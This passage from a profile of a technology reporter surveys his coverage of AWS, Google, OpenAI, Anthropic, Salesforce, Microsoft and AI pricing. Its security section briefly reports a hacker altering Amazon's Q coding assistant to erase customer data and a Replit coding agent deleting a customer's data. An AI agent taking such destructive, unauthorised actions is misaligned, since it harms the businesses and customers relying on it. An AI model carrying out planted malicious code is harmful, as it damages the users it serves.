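He also followed Amazon's attempt to rely less on Nvidia. He had expected Nvidia's customers to become harder to deal with. In October 2025 he reported in The Information that Amazon's custom chip powered most of Bedrock. He and Laura Mandaro then described non-Nvidia chips as Amazon's answer to the thin profits on renting out AI servers in Applied AI, a twice-weekly newsletter about how businesses use AI.

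The following April he reported in The Information that Amazon had hired a chip designer who used to work at Google, and that an early employee of Annapurna Labs, the Israeli chip startup Amazon bought in 2015 for $350 million, was leaving. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called demand for the company's Trainium AI chips "booming", and Pinterest has since committed to using them as part of a plan to spend $4 billion with AWS.

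In 2018 McLaughlin called Google's cloud a work in progress. In July 2025 he reported that it had gained ground among AI developers because it could run some models at a much lower price, according to a newsletter in The Information the next day. In December AWS and Google announced that they would make it easier for customers to move data between their clouds and build software that runs on both. McLaughlin and Aaron Holmes called this a reversal for AWS.

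### OpenAI and Anthropic compete for businesses

In January 2026 McLaughlin and Sri Muppidi published an exclusive in The Information, *OpenAI Aims to Lure Businesses From Anthropic*. A shorter piece on how OpenAI was adjusting its sales pitch described Anthropic as the provider businesses usually turned to. Although OpenAI was far better known to the public, it had to win business customers away from a smaller rival.

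Later reporting suggests that OpenAI made some progress. Muppidi reported in May that OpenAI had taken in about $5.7 billion in the first quarter, nearly $1 billion more than Anthropic. According to The Information, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and sales to businesses had helped. But the total includes consumer payments for ChatGPT, so it can't show which company was ahead among businesses.

In an earlier story for The Information, from August 2025, McLaughlin argued that businesses still preferred to pay for the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, despite talk of cheap and open-source alternatives. He cited an undisclosed revenue figure from Snowflake, a database company.

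A week later he and Holmes wrote about readers' reactions to a story on the rising cost of advanced AI. An OpenAI researcher had wondered where they got the idea that the best AI was supposed to get cheaper, and they answered that it came from Sam Altman, the researcher's boss.

In April 2026, McLaughlin and Holmes reported that Anthropic was changing its pricing to bill companies by how much they used its AI (*Anthropic Changes Pricing to Bill Firms Based on AI Use as Demand Jumps*, an exclusive in The Information). Software companies usually charge a fixed price per user, or "seat", so customers know what they will pay. But the seller loses money if enough users keep AI agents running all day, a risk that charging by use moves to the customer.

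Later reporting has supported this story. Perloff reported in June that many Anthropic customers had faced higher costs since the switch from seat-based plans, some of which had capped the price at $200 a month. Anthropic replied that the cost of getting important work done with its models falls with each generation. Both claims could be true if customers are using the models more.

Some customers accepted the price increase and others moved to open-source models, according to the extracts in Parekh. So the preference for brand-name models that McLaughlin had found the summer before was weaker than it looked, at least once the price went up.

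### How older software companies responded

McLaughlin and Amir Efrati noted in The Information that shares in companies such as Salesforce, Workday and Adobe had fallen by between 29 and 58 percent in the year to late January 2026. Investors feared that AI agents would do the work of business software, or at least reduce the number of people who needed a license for it.

McLaughlin wrote about Salesforce most often. In October 2025 he and Erin Woo reported that Marc Benioff, its chief executive, was changing the company's AI strategy to revive slowing growth. Benioff acknowledged a gap between what the technology could do and what customers were willing to buy.

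Two months later McLaughlin and Holmes reported that Salesforce executives had less trust in large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Efrati wrote in The Information that the story had "struck a major nerve" because business readers saw it as further evidence that marketing had overstated what the technology could do. The story describes one seller's view in 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since.

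His articles leave open whether AI will replace these companies' products. In November 2025 he and Holmes wrote that AI generally wasn't reliable enough to do so, although some customers were trying anyway. The January article with Efrati was headlined *Anthropic and JPMorgan Seem to Agree That AI Isn't Eating Enterprise Apps Yet*. Three weeks later he described how IDX Advisors, an investment firm in Arizona, was using AI to cut its software costs. In April he reported that Workday's chief technology officer, Peter Bailis, had left after less than a year to join Anthropic, which was trying to build its own human resources software.

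Some of the older companies tried to protect themselves by controlling access to their customers' data, because an AI agent is of little use to a company whose files it can't read. McLaughlin reported in July 2025 that Figma, which makes design software, had begun limiting outside firms' access to customers' projects. His source, the head of a startup that sells search tools to businesses, had an obvious interest in keeping that access.

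His most detailed story on the subject was *Microsoft Opens a New Front in the Fight Over Data for AI Agents*, published in The Information on 22 May 2026. He reported that Microsoft was blocking partners from connecting their data management tools to Power BI, which nearly all Fortune 500 companies use to analyse their operations.

The dispute was over the "semantic layer", where a company keeps the standard definitions of its business terms. One department may count a sale when the customer signs and another when the money arrives. An agent asked for last month's revenue needs to know which definition to use, so whoever supplies the definitions is hard to replace.

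According to a summary of the story in Digital Today, a South Korean news site, Databricks began testing a feature in early March that would let customers connect their data to such tools more easily. Microsoft blocked the feature from working with Power BI.

AtScale's *The Semantic Wars Are Here. Google, You're Next* also describes Microsoft cutting the connection. AtScale sells semantic software and benefits when customers are alarmed, but it quotes a Microsoft manager, Chris Webb, whose remarks suggest Microsoft had no plans to support such connections.

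McLaughlin described Databricks as Microsoft's "second horse" in 2023, and the two companies' relationship survived this dispute too. In July 2026 they expanded their partnership to bring more of Databricks' software into Microsoft's products, RCP (2026) reported.

On 28 May McLaughlin followed up with an article about Lowe's, the home improvement chain, which said that semantic data was making its AI agents better. This is his latest article with a known date. None from June to December 2026 has turned up.

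### Security and reliability

McLaughlin's reporting comes closest to AI safety in a few articles about AI tools that criminals could exploit or that made expensive mistakes.

In July 2025 he reported that a hacker had put malicious code into Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant. The headline, *Hacker Tweaks Amazon's AI Coding Tool to Erase Customers' Data*, describes what the altered tool was meant to do, but the story's summary mentions no customer who lost data. AWS said it had fixed the problem. In a second article, in Applied AI, McLaughlin criticised AWS for being slow to disclose it.

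That November he wrote in The Information about an "undo button" for AI agents that Rubrik, a data backup company, was testing. He explained that many companies' technology chiefs were reluctant to let agents handle critical work, citing a coding service from the startup Replit that had deleted a customer's data that summer. A tool like Rubrik's can restore deleted files but can't recall a payment or email an agent has already sent.

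In January 2026 he and Holmes reported that Tenzai, an AI security startup, had tested websites built with coding tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies. Attackers could trick the sites into leaking sensitive data or sending them money, according to The Information. Tenzai benefits when people worry about such flaws. Human programmers also build insecure websites, and the finding alone doesn't show that the AI tools do worse.

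These articles are about risks to businesses and their customers. His colleagues wrote The Information's main stories about government control of advanced models. In June 2026, The Information reported that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House about an Anthropic model before the government restricted it. The story involved Amazon, Anthropic and AI safety, but McLaughlin was not one of the four reporters credited.

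McLaughlin posts online as @KevKubernetes. He has not given his own views on AI risk or regulation in any known interview, talk or post.

### Newsletters and co-authors

Much of this work appeared in Applied AI. McLaughlin wrote or co-wrote 31 of 60 editions between late June 2025 and mid-March 2026, not counting September and early October. He wrote eight alone, 19 with Holmes, and the other four with Jing Yang, Ann Gehan, Laura Bratton and Efrati.

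The newsletter often builds on a news story from the same week. On 12 February 2026, for example, he and Holmes expanded on that day's report about software for managing AI agents from different suppliers. They wrote that older software companies thought they had advantages over OpenAI and Anthropic in selling such software.

He had a much smaller part in The Briefing, a newsletter about the day's news that comes out five times a week. Martin Peers usually writes it. McLaughlin wrote at least two editions alone in late 2025, both about companies he knew well. One compared new products from Amazon and Google with those of Glean, a startup that sells AI search to businesses. The other was about AWS and ran during the Las Vegas conference.

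Holmes has been his main co-author since "Free Rent" in 2022, and they resumed working together after McLaughlin returned. Besides the Anthropic and Salesforce stories, they reported in spring 2026 that Microsoft had frozen hiring in major cloud and sales groups.

Efrati has written with him for longer. In about 2017 they reported in The Information that Mesosphere, a cloud software startup, had given in to Kubernetes, a rival system for running programs across many servers. In about early 2021 they wrote *How Google Learned to Embrace Its Inner Oracle*.

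Most of his other joint work from his first stint was also about cloud computing and business software. In 2019 he and Priya Anand wrote about Kubernetes, and he and Tom Dotan wrote about technical problems at Disney's new streaming service. In April 2023 he, Holmes and Anissa Gardizy examined how ChatGPT was affecting 13 software companies.

Since his return, he has also reported on deals with colleagues. He, Valida Pau and Katie Roof reported that Snowflake was in talks to buy Observe, which monitors software for faults, for about $1 billion. He also reported with Julia Hornstein and Stephanie Palazzolo that a startup that helps developers choose between AI models was nearing a $1.3 billion valuation.

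### Counting the headlines

The table gives a rough measure of how far his reporting has shifted towards AI labs. It counts the headlines in The Information's archive of his work that name a lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic. It excludes Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, because he has always covered them.

| Date of articles | Headlines | Headlines naming an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
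| About 2017 | 5 | 0 |
| February and November 2019 | 10 | 0 |
| May 2022 | 5 | 0 |
| April 2023 | 5 | 1 |
| July to December 2025 | 30 | 5 |
| January to April 2026 | 15 | 6 |

The sample of 70 headlines is small and not random, so it is only illustrative. The number of headlines that name a lab varies a lot between pages of five. One page from October 2025 has three, and another from the same month has one.

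Headlines also don't always name a story's subject. In February 2019 he wrote *AI Can Now Generate Convincing-Sounding News Articles*, which was probably about GPT-2, the language model OpenAI announced that month. "Free Rent" names OpenAI, but it came out six months after the articles in the 2022 sample. The 2023 figure would be two if ChatGPT counted as a lab's name.

None of the 20 headlines from before ChatGPT's release mentions an AI lab, while 11 of the 45 from 2025 and 2026 do. The labs had become far more important to the companies he covered, so he could have written about them more often without changing his beat. In 2026, nine of the 15 headlines mention no lab. Some of those stories cover The Information's more traditional business subjects, such as a rise in Intel's shares.
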